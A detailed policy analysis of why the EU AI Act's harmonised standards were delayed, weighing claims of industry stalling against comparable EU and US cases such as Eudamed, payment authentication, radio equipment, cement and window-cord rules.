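The quality management standard, EN 18286, went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), a sales page for the draft. The national bodies approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said the Commission was expected to cite it later that year. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission's decision citing the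 standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates publication to October, but that is the month of the citation.

Firms that follow EN 18286 can now claim a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Quality management is one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request.

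Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), an update from Denmark's national standards body, reports the status of the other drafts on 10 July 2026. Those on risk management and cybersecurity were out for public consultation until 30 July, and one on logging until 20 August. The drafts on bias and data quality were with the Commission, and Danish Standards expected them to go to consultation in September.

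On 21 October, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission had taken three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, a standard adopted the next day would not have provided a presumption of conformity until late January 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it again.

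### The October 2025 acceleration

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and changed the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish each draft. The working groups would then receive it "for information and final comments", and it would go to public enquiry as usual.

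The larger change is that if the national bodies support a draft and it skips the formal vote, JTC 21 defers the enquiry comments to the next version, which it starts immediately.

Suppose an equality body reads the draft on bias and points out that its test would miss discrimination against older women because it checks age and sex only separately. Under the normal procedure, the committee would consider the comment before the final vote. On the fast track, the standard could be published with the flawed test, and firms could use it until the next version came out. A national body could still vote against the draft at the enquiry, but it would have to reject the whole text to get one test changed.

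Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. CMS does not name them, so it is unclear whether they worked for companies that would be subject to the duties, for campaign groups or for someone else. A firm that wanted delay would have disliked the measures, but so would a consumer representative who was about to lose the chance to correct a draft.

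CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. That is true, but comments matter less if nobody has to act on them before publication.

Finishing the standards faster could also mean covering less. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight*, reported that the drafters were weighing broader coverage of the Act's legal duties against further delay. A standard that arrived on time but omitted some duties could leave firms to work out for themselves how to show that they met those duties.

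The fast track removes some of a firm's opportunities to stall. Experts outside the small group get only one round of final comments before the enquiry. But experts inside the group have more power than before, and CEN-CENELEC did not identify the members or their employers in its announcement.

The measures will probably miss their target of making the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The drafts on bias and data quality were not due to enter consultation until September. The consultation on the quality management draft ran from the end of October to January, so one of similar length starting in September would end in late November or December. That would leave a few weeks at most to publish the standards, and no time for the Commission to assess and cite them.

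### A hard job on a short timetable

The first request gave the committee 23 months to write standards on ten subjects. The internet standards in Simcoe's study each took a little over two years on average, so the timetable was optimistic even if nothing unusual delayed the work.

Smith, who has written several explanations of the standards, notes that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The Commission's request requires objectively verifiable criteria wherever they apply. To set such criteria for human oversight, a committee might have to decide how to test whether a recruiter would notice CV-ranking software wrongly rejecting good candidates, and how often the recruiter must notice. It can't look up the answers in an older standard. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 decision that the subjects are "technically complex and novel".

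The order in which the drafts have advanced fits this explanation. Quality management came first, and the committee had the most to borrow on that subject, including a published international standard for AI. Data quality and bias are among the last. CMS also says consensus has been especially difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. But strict standards on data and bias could be expensive for firms, so the order doesn't rule out industry resistance as a cause of the delay.

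The committee also had to start before the law was finished. The May 2023 request was based on the Commission's proposal for the Act, which lawmakers changed before the final version appeared on 12 July 2024. The drafters could not finish mapping their standards to articles that might still change. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard exactly two years after the final text appeared, an ordinary length of time for a standard.

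This explains only part of the delay, because the Commission kept the same ten subjects when it replaced the request in 2025. Drafters could have worked on test methods for accuracy or cybersecurity while lawmakers argued over the wording.

The European Commission's feedback also came late. Its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. Besides the faults described in the previous section, they found problems with the structure and scope of the standards, which take a lot of work to fix at that stage. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its officials regularly attend JTC 21 meetings, which helps them identify such problems early. If so, either their advice was not clear enough or the drafters did not follow it.

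Clearer advice in 2023 might have shortened the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard came out in December 2023. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final law. By then the request was a year old. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of drafting by more than a year.

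But the dispute can't explain the whole delay. If it added twelve months, the quality management standard would still have been adopted around July 2025 without it, all else equal, which is after the first deadline. For most of the other subjects, there is no comparable estimate of how much delay such disputes caused.

The committee's size probably slowed the work as well. Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and also mentions the standards bodies' limited resources. Both explanations can be true, because more members usually means more interests to reconcile, but few members write the text, as the previous section described. That is presumably why CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to a small group.

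Nobody has measured how many months each of these causes added. Together they could easily explain a delay of a year or more without anyone stalling on purpose, though deliberate stalling could still have happened.

### The accusation against industry

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, blames companies. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (February 2026), it wrote that the industry actors calling to "stop the clock" on the Act were "the same who are mainly responsible for delaying this process of standardisation". It said civil society and "standardisation organisations" had consistently made this accusation.

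BEUC's only source is EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which 43 organisations and nine individuals signed on 9 July 2025. BEUC was one of the four organisations that drafted the letter, according to *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) by ECNL, a group that works on civil-society law. The 2026 paper therefore repeats BEUC's earlier accusation and does not independently confirm it.

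The letter says that "industry actors are currently those mainly responsible for delaying this process", but gives no source. The previous sentence cites Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, but for the separate claim that industry heavily influences standard-setting. The letter names no company and describes no incident. It also doesn't say whether companies meant to delay the law or only slowed the standards by arguing over their content.

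The letter complains about calls for a pause from "parts of industry" and then blames "industry actors" for the delay, without clearly saying that they are the same companies. BEUC later said that they are, but added no evidence. The reference to standardisation organisations is also somewhat overstated, because the only signatory that works mainly on standardisation is ANEC, which represents consumers in the process. Neither CEN nor CENELEC signed.

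Still, the accusation deserves some weight because some signatories saw the drafting firsthand. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman lists 5Rights, another signatory, among the civil-society groups active in the drafting.

Insiders might also give no examples because CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct tells experts not to reveal who other participants are or whom they work for when using information from outside the official minutes, unless those people consent. A member who watched a company stall a draft would therefore find it hard to name the company publicly. This makes the lack of named cases weaker evidence that companies didn't stall drafts than it would be in a more open process. However, the signatories were campaigning against a postponement, and blaming industry for the missing standards helped their case.

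ANEC (2025) gave its own, more careful account in a reply to a Commission consultation that autumn. It described "a lack of understanding and awareness as well as obfuscation" about what standards should contain and how to draft them, and listed this alongside the subject's technical complexity and an "inefficient management system". ANEC did not say who was obfuscating or why. An expert might confuse a discussion to gain time, but also to weaken the text or protect a process their employer already uses.

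ANEC also wrote that it had been raising concerns about the real reasons for the delays "for the last two years", which means since about autumn 2023. If the obfuscation started then, it began well before the public campaign for a pause. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act at that time and had not fixed its start dates, so a fight over content is a more natural explanation.

Corporate Europe Observatory published its report collecting suspicions of deliberate delay in January 2025, so those suspicions also predate the campaign. They may be right, but the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is poor evidence for them, for the reasons given in the previous section.

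### What the other side said

CEN-CENELEC has blamed nobody for the delay. In April 2025 it said the extra time would let the standards reflect the state of the art and secure consensus among European stakeholders. In October it described the committee as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation and called inclusiveness "a defining feature" of the work. Neither statement addresses the claim that companies were responsible. A standards body depends on its members' goodwill, so it would probably be reluctant to accuse any of them in public.

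In their statements, companies present the missing standards as a problem they did not cause. On 26 June 2025, CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, called for a halt to the Act's implementation while the necessary standards were missing or late. It said companies needed "a fair chance to comply and compete", according to Stieffatre, in *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. CCIA Europe said this two weeks before the joint letter, so it was making industry's case for a pause rather than answering the accusation.

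Like industry's later requests for particular start dates, this appeal doesn't reveal motives, because a firm that had helped cause the shortage could have made the same appeal.

Industry was also divided over the pause. According to BEUC, the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, opposed it. Its members sell the assessments that the Act requires, so a postponement would cost them business.

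### Could the calls for a pause have slowed the work?

Firms could see that late standards might postpone their duties even without a readiness trigger. In early June 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the Act, said that if the standards weren't ready in time, "we must not rule out postponing certain parts" of it. CCIA Europe made its appeal later that month. In early July, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, as Kroet reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*.

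Out-Law News cited a Politico report that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, and that the state of the standards would influence the decision. The end of August was also the new deadline for the standards. So by July, any company following the news could see that each missed deadline made a delay to the rules more likely.

This was weaker than a readiness trigger, because lawmakers could still have kept the original dates. But it gave firms a similar reason for delay, and it came while most of the standards were unfinished. In the earlier rough calculation for an invented hiring-software company, letting a standard run late would pay if the chance of a sixteen-month postponement was above about one in three. By the summer of 2025, a company could reasonably have thought the chance was that high.

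Some people who wanted a pause did not link it to the standards. In September, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, whose 2024 competitiveness report shaped much of the Commission's agenda, called for a pause until the "drawbacks" of the high-risk rules were better understood (Kroet and Genovese, in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). Finishing the standards would not have met that demand, so a firm that agreed with Draghi had a reason to ask for a pause whether or not the standards were ready.

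In April 2025, before Virkkunen's remark, CEN-CENELEC already expected the work to continue into 2026. That put at least some of the standards eight months or more behind their original deadline, and the campaign can't have caused that part of the delay.

The calls for a pause could have contributed to the later delay. In April, CEN-CENELEC expected the remaining steps to take much of 2025 and part of 2026 "for some deliverables". By October it was aiming for the last quarter of 2026, and most of the standards now look likely to miss that target too. So a large part of the delay, perhaps a year or more for the slowest drafts, built up after the calls had begun. Some of it surely reflects ordinary optimism in the schedules. Projects that are already late tend to get later, and the committee had left the hard subjects until last.

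The formal trigger had much less time to affect anyone. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and by the end of March 2026 both the Council and Parliament had settled on fixed dates, so companies following the negotiations had about four months to respond to it. Several drafts went out for public consultation that spring, which suggests that firms had not stopped the work. But the emergency measures were speeding up the drafts over the same months and could have hidden a smaller slowdown.

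A better test would be whether the companies that asked for a pause had experts on the committee, and whether those experts became less helpful after June 2025. Even the first part is difficult to check. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that each expert's entry on the committee's online platform shows only the national standards body that appointed them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had the most people among the members it could identify. Kroet and Out-Law News name only a handful of the more than 40 signatories of the chief executives' letter, and none of these three companies is among them.

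With that many companies on the letter and more than 200 experts on the committee, some companies were probably represented on both. That would be weak evidence that they delayed the standard. A company's expert may be an engineer who wants the standard finished, while its chief executive signs a letter that the public affairs department drafted. Large companies often ask for a later start date while working on the standard in case they don't get it.

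### The code of practice that was also late

The Act places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2025, and the companies were waiting for a code of practice, a voluntary set of rules to help them comply. Under Article 56, the code should have been ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and only 23 days before the duties began.

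The chief executives' letter asked for a pause on these duties as well as on the high-risk ones. Kroet and Genovese report that Google and others wanted a grace period. The duties still started on time, even though a text that firms were waiting for came late. This suggests that lateness alone need not lead to a postponement.

This one case supports few further conclusions. The code was never as late as the standards, and it arrived before the duties started, so lawmakers never had to decide whether to enforce those duties without a code. By contrast, they faced the start date for the high-risk duties with almost none of the standards finished.

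They also had little opportunity to move the date for general-purpose models. The chief executives wrote to request a delay about a month before the duties began, but the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. The date might have stayed in place simply because the request came too late.

Keeping the start date also cost companies less than it might seem, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models in the first year. Kroet quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that enforcement would begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. A company that needed a few more months with the code could therefore take them at little financial risk. Austria later proposed a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, in which duties would start on time and penalties would come later.

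The Commission appointed the experts who drafted the code. Companies commented on the drafts and lobbied over them, but the experts did not need their consent to finish. A firm therefore could not delay the code by withholding its agreement, whereas it might be able to delay a standard that way in JTC 21. Article 56 also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if the code could not be finished by 2 August, so delay might have left companies with rules they liked less.

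The code still serves in place of a standard. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to the code as a comparable tool. Following the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the duties on makers of these models have now applied for sixteen months without that legal protection. The lack of the same protection helped to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

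## What happened under earlier EU rules that waited for standards or tools?

Before the AI Act, the EU had passed several laws whose duties waited for a standard or a tool. Four of them covered medical devices, online payments, wireless products and building materials. They differ in how much control industry had over the start date. Makers of medical devices had almost none, because the Commission was building the database they were waiting for.

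### Eudamed, the late medical-device database

Eudamed is the EU's database of medical devices. Firms, assessment bodies and authorities are supposed to record in it which devices are on sale, who makes them, which certificates cover them and what has gone wrong with them. The duty to use it was scheduled to start on 26 May 2020, along with most of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the EU's main law on medical devices.

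If unforeseeable circumstances kept the database from working fully by that date, the duties would instead start six months after the Commission published a notice that it was working. The law set no latest date by which they had to start.

Advisera's *Article 34*, a copy of the relevant provision, shows that the Commission was supposed to aim for a notice by 25 March 2020. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/2371* (2025), the notice it eventually published on 27 November 2025, covered only four of the six modules. Those four became compulsory on 28 May 2026, six years and two days after the original date of 26 May 2020, according to *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), an update from the Irish regulator, HPRA. The first year of that delay was due to the pandemic, which led lawmakers to postpone the whole law to May 2021.

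Between 2021 and 2024, the forecast dates moved back by more years than had passed. In 2021 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a group of national authorities, expected a launch in May 2022. By January 2024, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) put compulsory use of all six modules in the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, with some transition periods running into 2029.

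The wording of the trigger made the delay worse. Three modules had been open for voluntary use since 2020 and 2021, but the Commission could publish its notice only when the whole database worked. The unfinished module on clinical investigations (studies that test devices on patients) therefore held back the finished ones. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lawmakers blamed that module's technical complexity and changed the trigger so that the duties tied to each part of the database start six months after that part's notice. This brought the first duties forward by at least sixteen months compared with the Commission's forecast.

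The Commission still controlled the timing. An independent auditor reported on the four modules on 18 June 2025. The Commission then took more than five months to publish its notice, which delayed the duties by the same amount of time.

Firms can't have caused any of this delay by stalling a standards committee, because there was no committee. Many firms probably wanted the database sooner. Until it was ready, the older directives' reporting and registration duties continued, often through national systems. The European Commission expected Eudamed to save manufacturers from registering the same device several times. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) writes that the long wait brought legal uncertainty, parallel structures and a significant extra administrative burden.

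Suppose a maker of hip implants spends €2,000 a month on separate registrations in eight countries, and Eudamed would cost it €500 a month. Each month of delay costs the company €1,500, so *c* is negative in the earlier formula for the gain from delay. A firm that sells in only one country saves less from a shared database and might have preferred to put off learning a new system, but it couldn't have delayed Eudamed by objecting to a draft, because there was none.

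The 2017 law required all member states, from 26 May 2027, to assess clinical investigations jointly when a firm runs one in several countries. The 2024 amendment also replaced this fixed date with a readiness trigger. The requirement now starts five years after the Commission publishes the notice for the clinical module, again with no latest start date. BSI, a British standards and certification group, reported in 2026 that this module was still under development. Even if the Commission published the notice on 1 January 2027, the procedure would not bind every member state until 2032.

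### Payment security and the shops that were not ready

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, tightened checks on who is making a payment. Its rule on "strong customer authentication" normally requires banks and other payment firms to ask for two kinds of proof when someone pays online. For example, a customer buying €80 shoes might confirm the payment with a fingerprint in her banking app, which proves both who she is and that she has her phone.

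The duty started 18 months after detailed technical standards entered into force. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, drafted the standards, and the Commission adopted them. Banks, shops and payment start-ups could comment and lobby, but the EBA did not need their agreement. The directive set no latest date for the duty to start if the standards were delayed.

The EBA had until 13 January 2017 to submit its draft and delivered it on 23 February, 41 days late. The Commission then wanted changes, some of which the EBA opposed, and did not adopt the final text until November. The standards appeared in the Official Journal on 13 March 2018, after Parliament and the Council had a chance to object. The duty therefore started on 14 September 2019.

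Publication came fourteen months after the EBA's deadline, and the EBA's own lateness explains only about six weeks of that delay. Because a regulator did the drafting, industry consensus was not needed, but a disagreement between two public bodies could still delay the start.

Eighteen months was also too short for online card payments. In June 2019 the EBA let national authorities give firms limited extra time to comply, and in October it set 31 December 2020 as the deadline. The legal duty started on schedule, but for some firms enforcement came up to fifteen and a half months later.

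Banks could not comply alone, and this was the main difficulty. Online shops had to change their checkout pages so that a bank could ask the customer for the second proof, although the legal duty fell on the payment firms. If a shop had not made the change, its customer's bank might have had to decline an ordinary purchase. The trigger depended on the text of the standards, and nobody had to confirm that shops were ready to use them.

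As with the AI Act's original dates, a firm hoping for more time had a reason to prepare slowly, because authorities could not enforce the rule against many unready shops without blocking sales. But being unready is poor evidence that a shop delayed on purpose, since a small shop might have been waiting for its software supplier. The outcome resembled what Austria later proposed for the AI Act.

### Radio equipment and a date that moved once

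The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers wireless products such as baby monitors and smartwatches. In 2022 the Commission added cybersecurity duties on network harm, personal data and privacy, and fraud. These duties had a fixed start date of 1 August 2024.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver harmonised standards by 30 September 2023, which would have left firms ten months to use them before the duties began. On 20 July 2023, before that deadline, it adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023), which postponed the duties by a year. The Commission described the subjects that the standards had to address as "very complex".

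The European Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that it was granting the extension in response to a request from CEN and CENELEC, and that a further extension was not justified. It chose the new date so that the standards would be available before the duties began. Some testing laboratories had said they were already prepared, but the Commission replied that manufacturers could still comply early.

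The laboratories' readiness is weaker evidence than it seems. A laboratory may be able to test a baby monitor's password protection, but the manufacturer still has to redesign the product if it fails the test. The laboratories also stood to lose business from a postponement, like the testing companies that opposed a pause in the AI Act.

CEN and CENELEC published the standards, the EN 18031 series, in August 2024. Without the postponement, the duties would have started with no cited standard in place. The Commission cited the series on 30 January 2025, six months before the new start date, but with restrictions. Under one restriction, a product that let users choose not to set a password did not get the full presumption of conformity.

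While manufacturers waited, nearly all of them had to plan to pay a notified body, an officially approved outside assessor, to check their compliance, as Smith explains. This was more expensive than assessing these cybersecurity features themselves, which the directive allowed only if they fully applied cited harmonised standards.

Suppose a company sells ten models of baby monitor and an outside assessment costs €15,000 for each. If the duties begin without a standard, the company must pay €150,000. If lawmakers postpone the duties until the standard is ready, it avoids that cost and gets another year without the duties. The company therefore has a strong reason to ask for a postponement, but slowing the standard to obtain one would be risky. If the Commission refused, the company would have to pay for assessments that it had helped make necessary.

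The Commission reduced that risk by deciding early. The postponement appeared in the Official Journal in October 2023, nine months before the original start date. Firms that had already booked assessments could cancel some of them, and firms that had put off preparing benefited from having waited.

The standards bodies' request shows that late drafting led directly to a later date, even under a fixed-date rule. It does not show whether the manufacturers on the committee caused the late drafting. The Commission had allowed about a year for standards on a new and difficult subject, so the standards could easily have been late without any stalling.

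The duties applied from the second date, 1 August 2025 (Product Compliance Institute, 2025). A postponed date can therefore keep some credibility, although this one was easy to keep because the standards had arrived. Moving it again would also have been simpler than under the AI Act, because the Commission had set the date in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it can amend itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

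### Construction products and the wait for a citation

Under the EU's 2011 law on construction products, a manufacturer must declare a product's performance and put the CE mark on it once a harmonised standard covers that product. Without such a standard, these duties do not apply unless the manufacturer takes them on voluntarily through a European Technical Assessment, a separate route for new or unusual products. Each citation of a standard in the Official Journal is therefore a readiness trigger for one group of products, usually followed by a transition period. The law sets no longstop date after which the duties would apply even without a standard.

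A maker of insulation boards might want to postpone the cost of testing them and declaring how well they insulate. But it might also want the CE mark quickly, because the mark lets it sell the boards across the EU without meeting each country's own marking rules. The same citation brings both the duty and easier access to the market, so many firms have good reason to want it.

The Commission became more cautious about citing harmonised standards after the Court of Justice of the European Union treated one as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had sued a supplier whose aggregate had damaged a building, and the dispute depended partly on the standard. The judges stressed that a standard gets its legal effects from the Commission's publication of the reference to it, as the RENFORCE Blog (2017)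 explains.

After the ruling, the Commission had more reason to treat each citation as a legal act it was responsible for. Tartaro's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, summarises complaints from ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. ETSI said the Commission had begun to check standards for "legal certainty" as well as technical quality, which significantly delayed citations. The Commission also commented late in the process and sometimes rejected standards that its own consultants had accepted.

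As a standards body, ETSI has an interest in blaming the officials who reject its work. But according to Tartaro, the Commission's own evaluation of the system also lists the new legal checks among the causes of delay, along with poor-quality drafts, for which the standards bodies are partly responsible. A late citation can therefore result from excessive checks by the Commission, a poor draft by the committee, or both.

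### Who held up the cement standard?

EN 197-1, the main European standard for common cements, was the first harmonised standard in Europe. Its 2011 version still had harmonised status in early 2026, according to the database entry *EN 197-1:2011* in the Czech Information system Product regulation. Smith says work on a revision has dragged on for over a decade.

Established cement makers still had to meet their duties during the delay, because the old standard covered their products. The delay mainly affected cements that the old standard left out, including some with lower carbon emissions. Most cement contains clinker, which producers make by heating limestone and other minerals, releasing a lot of carbon dioxide. Several newer cements replace some or all of the clinker.

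Cembureau, the European cement producers' association, presents its members as victims of the blocked revision. In *Harmonised cement standards for the single market*, its comments on the Commission's standardisation plans, it says the blocked revision delayed the sale of new lower-carbon cements. The industry turned instead to EN 197-5, a non-harmonised European standard for such cements. Cembureau wanted the Commission to keep legal questions separate from technical ones and to issue binding guidance on drafting.

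EN 197-5 shows that the experts could agree on a technical text for those cements. If disagreement among producers had been the main obstacle, they would have struggled to finish that standard too. This makes Cembureau's account of this part of the delay believable. The account points to the harmonised system, in which the Commission must approve the text, more than to stalling by industry.

A 2025 dispute suggests the opposite. In February, the Commission drafted a request that included a new standard for alkali-activated cements, which can use by-products from industries such as steel and aluminium. In April, it replaced that standard with a technical report, which would not help producers get their cement onto the market.

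In ECOS's *Joint letter on the Draft Standardisation Request for cement* (2025), 19 signatories blamed heavy pressure from makers of traditional Portland cement, who they said had used their dominant position in CEN. They said CEN's cement committee, TC 51, had refused to write standards for several rival cements on the grounds that the technologies were not mature enough, a reason they called unsubstantiated.

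The signatories wanted the market opened to new cements, so their account needs checking too. They give reasons to doubt the committee's argument about alkali-activated cements. Producers developed these materials over 50 years ago, and the signatories say that Britain, the United States and Canada already have suitable standards. But they offer no minutes or messages showing that pressure from Portland cement companies caused the Commission to change its draft. The committee could also have been sincerely cautious about a material that may have to support a bridge for a century.

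Both accounts could be true. Established producers may have wanted a quick revision covering their own lower-carbon products while resisting a standard for a rival material. If the accusation is right, they resisted it to keep competitors out rather than to postpone their own duties. A company can have that motive even when a longstop or fixed date stops it from gaining time.

The European Commission made the new request in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.7.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Cembureau says this request is the basis for the current revision, which TC 51 leads. The German standards body, DIN (2026), lists a draft of the revised EN 197-1 in its catalogue with an edition date of August 2026, about a year after the request.

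That pace suggests that drafting was not the main reason for the earlier wait, although the committee may have reused text from previous attempts. Nobody has published a breakdown of how many months each cause added to the delay. The Commission's side of the system probably held up the lower-carbon cements that producers already agreed on, while the committee's own refusal was a more direct obstacle for some rival cements.

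The letter's signatories asked the Commission to write the missing standards itself if CEN kept refusing. They argue that the EU's new construction products law, adopted in 2024, gives the Commission a way to do so. As with common specifications under the AI Act, the threat would work only if the committee believed the Commission would act on it.

### How the four cases compare

| Rule | What started the duties | Who controlled readiness | Longstop date | Delay | Main cause |
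|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eudamed | Commission notice, plus 6 months | Commission, after an audit | None | 6 years for the first four modules | Building the database, and a trigger that needed every module |
| Payment authentication | Technical standards, plus 18 months | EBA and Commission | None | 14 months from the EBA's deadline to publication, then up to 15½ months of relaxed enforcement | Disagreement between public bodies, then unready online shops |
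| Radio equipment | Fixed date | CEN and CENELEC for the text, Commission for citation | Not needed | 1 year | Late standards on a difficult subject |
| Construction products (cement) | Citation of a standard, usually with a transition period | CEN and Commission | None | Over a decade for the revision | Disputed between industry and the Commission |

Public bodies caused or prolonged the delay in at least two of the four cases, and probably in the cement case too. The longest delay with a clear cause was Eudamed's, where industry had the least control. So a late start under a readiness trigger is not, on its own, good evidence that firms stalled.

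The cases are much weaker evidence that firms don't stall. In the radio and cement cases, manufacturers took part in the drafting, and outsiders cannot see what they did there. The firms in the Eudamed case had little to gain from delay and no easy way to cause it, so we can learn little from their behaviour about how firms with both a motive and an opportunity would act.

These four cases also can't show how common long delays are. They attracted attention partly because something went wrong, and lawyers and journalists have little to write about when a standard arrives on time. Adding more late cases would not correct this bias.

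Tartaro reports that the Commission evaluated the Standardisation Regulation in 2024 and found that harmonised standards take six years on average. Drafting and reaching consensus typically take three of those years. Most of the harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal at the time were more than five years old.

On these figures, about half of the time passes in the stages where a firm on the committee has the most direct influence. Stalling in those stages could explain at most that share of the time, because even a committee working at full speed needs time to write a standard. The stages also can't be separated cleanly, because a vague draft can cause a delay later, at the citation stage.

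The AI Act's first standard also looks less slow when compared with the average. The Commission cited it well under six years after requesting it, though the average may include preparatory work done before a request.

Tartaro describes another reason for slowness, unrelated to firms' compliance costs. The Commission can send its requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. If one of them is late, usually no other body can take over the work, so the three may have little reason to speed up their procedures. A firm that wanted delay could benefit from this without doing anything.

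The six-year average mixes standards that bring new duties with those that mainly open a market. A more useful comparison would follow many standards of both kinds through the same stages. If firms stall to postpone duties, the standards that bring them should take longer to draft than the others, after allowing for technical difficulty.

None of the four rules combined a readiness trigger with a longstop date, as the Commission proposed for the AI Act, so they cannot directly show whether firms would stop resisting a standard as the longstop approached. They do show that duties can be long delayed without a longstop, since lawmakers had to amend the Eudamed trigger before any of the duties tied to it began.

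## What happened when US safety rules depended on industry standards?

Under US consumer law, a good enough industry standard can prevent the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from making a binding rule. The CPSC regulates products from window blinds to power tools, and since 1981 Congress has required it to prefer voluntary standards to its own rules.

This gives American firms a reason to want a finished standard that is just strict enough for the CPSC to accept. Under a readiness trigger, by contrast, a European firm that wants to put off its duties gains if the standard stays unfinished.

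### When the CPSC must leave a risk to industry

Under *15 USC 2056*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must rely on a voluntary standard if following it would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk and firms are likely to comply with it substantially. To issue a binding rule, the CPSC must find that at least one of these conditions fails, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. CPSC officials told government auditors that these requirements can complicate and prolong their work, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Challenge of Keeping Hazardous Consumer Products Off the Market* (2014).

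The second condition is hard to judge without data. The law tells the CPSC to monitor compliance with the standards it relies on, but GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* reported in 2012 that nobody routinely tracked it. Industry participants generally thought compliance was high.

Industry can delay a binding rule with a standard it has not yet written. The CPSC may begin a rulemaking with an advance notice, which must invite anyone to submit a plan for writing or revising a voluntary standard. If the CPSC later proposes a binding rule, it must explain why those plans would not produce an adequate standard "within a reasonable period of time". A credible plan from industry therefore gives the CPSC a reason to wait, much as a nearly finished draft standard gives the European Commission a reason not to write common specifications.

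In 1990, Congress limited the CPSC's power to defer to unfinished voluntary standards. The CPSC can now end a rulemaking in favour of a voluntary standard only if the standard is "in existence", according to the U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules*. It also can't reject a petition because of a draft standard.

A standard counts as existing once the body that wrote it has given it final approval, whatever its effective date. An industry can therefore approve a revision shortly before the CPSC votes, and the CPSC may have to judge the revision before any products built to it are on sale, when nobody has injury data on them. By the time that data was available, the industry could have revised the standard again.

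### Window cords: seven revisions and a cancelled rule

Young children can strangle themselves on the cords that raise and lower window blinds. The CPSC counted at least 209 deaths and near-misses among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2021. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) adopted a voluntary standard in 1996 and has revised it seven times.

| Date | What happened |
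|---|---|
| 1996 | The WCMA adopts its first standard |
| 2013 | Consumer groups petition the CPSC for a binding rule |
| 2018 | The WCMA's revised standard removes most accessible cords from ready-made blinds, but not from custom ones |
| January 2022 | The CPSC proposes the same limits for custom blinds, and the WCMA presents a revision of its own |
| August 2022 | The WCMA approves its revision, to take effect in June 2024 |
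| November 2022 | The CPSC issues its rule, to take effect on 30 May 2023 |
| January 2023 | A federal appeals court suspends the rule |
| September 2023 | The court cancels the rule |

The gap in the 2018 standard was large because custom products make up 44% of units sold. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the CPSC in court, points out in *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass'n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that a cord on a custom blind is just as dangerous to a child as one on a ready-made blind.

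The WCMA's 2022 revision closed only part of that gap. It banned free-hanging cords on custom blinds but still allowed loops held taut by a device that the buyer had to attach to the wall. The CPSC objected that buyers could leave the device unattached. The revision also allowed retractable systems that exposed up to 36 inches of cord when pulled.

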